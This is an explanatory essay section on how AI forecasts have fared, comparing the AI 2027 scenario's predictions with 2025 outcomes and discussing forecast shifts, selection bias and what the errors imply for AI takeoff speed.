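
Reality has been slower than the AI 2027 scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that progress during 2025 went at about 65 percent of the pace it had predicted. The size of the gap varies a great deal between measures:

- **Software benchmarks.** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent.
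- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- **Time horizons.** Progress was at 104 percent of the predicted pace according to the model behind the scenario, but 66 percent according to the graph the group had published, which contained an error.
- **Help with AI research.** AI sped up research less than predicted.

The last of these misses came partly from overestimating how much AI was already helping when the group wrote AI 2027, because METR's experiment with programmers hadn't come out yet. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) says its estimate of how much AI was helping in late 2025 is about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025. AI's usefulness may have grown quickly during the year, but from a lower level than the group thought.

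The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. In mid-2026 the group raised its estimate to roughly 70 to 90 percent, after dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the comparison.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half, which is gradual rather than fast. The AI Futures Project expects slower growth in computing power and staff to stretch this to about two years. But this calculation uses the pace of 2025, when people did most of the research, to predict how fast AI systems would progress by themselves. If the scenario's estimate of *r* is also wrong, the takeoff could be much shorter or longer.

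Forecasts about AI have moved in both directions. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 at the start of 2025 to October 2032 by late July 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later during 2025. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its estimate of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

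The date forecast on Metaculus can move later even if the earlier forecast wasn't wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 11 percent, so the median is six years away. If eighteen months pass without it, the median is still six years away, so the date has moved back by eighteen months. This is close to what happened on Metaculus. Its forecasters may also have responded to particular disappointments, but we can't tell from the change in the date alone.

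The dates also depend on definitions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives 2050 for a system that beats all but the best tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, on at least 90 percent of tasks and at no more than five times the cost. That is when the expert expects most of the panel to agree that such a system has arrived, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute revised its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it had presented forecasts of this kind, according to comments on its introduction to the panel. None of these forecasts of general AI has come due, so we don't yet know how accurate they are.

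### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasts have erred in both directions. Benchmark scores have more often been above the median forecast than below it, especially in the 2022 tournament, and revenue has been higher than expected. But forecasts of how much AI would help with research have mostly been too high, at least through 2025.

By contrast, one recent measure of research ability grew faster than forecasters would have expected. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency with which models use experiments, compared with human experts, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Between then and Opus 5.5's release in September 2026, efficiency would have grown 1.6-fold on the old trend, but at the new rate it grew almost ninefold. The quality of the models' final results in the same projects, however, kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sign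 of acceleration.

Choosing one of these measures over the other can greatly change a takeoff forecast. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improving research judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation and warn that their tasks are easier to check than real AI research.

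The tendency of benchmark forecasts to underestimate progress is also weaker evidence than it seems. The three tests in the 2022 tournament all measured language models, so one unexpected improvement could raise every score. Three such underestimates are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one. Forecasters are also asked about popular, unsolved benchmarks, which companies work hard to improve on. Progress may be slower on tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

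Selecting forecasts after the outcomes are known can also make them look biased when they aren't. Someone who picks the most striking advances of the past few years and then looks up the forecasts will find that most were too low, just as the temperature forecast usually is on a record-hot day. The tournament and the surveys largely avoid this problem because the organizers chose the questions in advance.

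Errors in both directions call for a wider distribution. If a forecaster predicts a gain of 10 points four times and the actual gains are 4, 16, 7 and 13, the average gain is 10, so there is no reason to raise or lower the next forecast, but a range of 9 to 11 would be much too narrow. If the gains are instead 13, 15, 14 and 14, the forecaster should predict about 14 next time. Someone who expects benchmark scores to rise as slowly as superforecasters expected in 2022 should probably raise their forecast in the same way.

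Such a correction would also affect takeoff speed, since faster progress now suggests a faster start. In the earlier model with φ at 0.5, for example, cutting the first doubling from four months to two makes the takeoff fast instead of gradual. Past forecasts can help correct the estimate of the first doubling, but we can't use them to estimate φ, because they cover a period when people still did most of the research.
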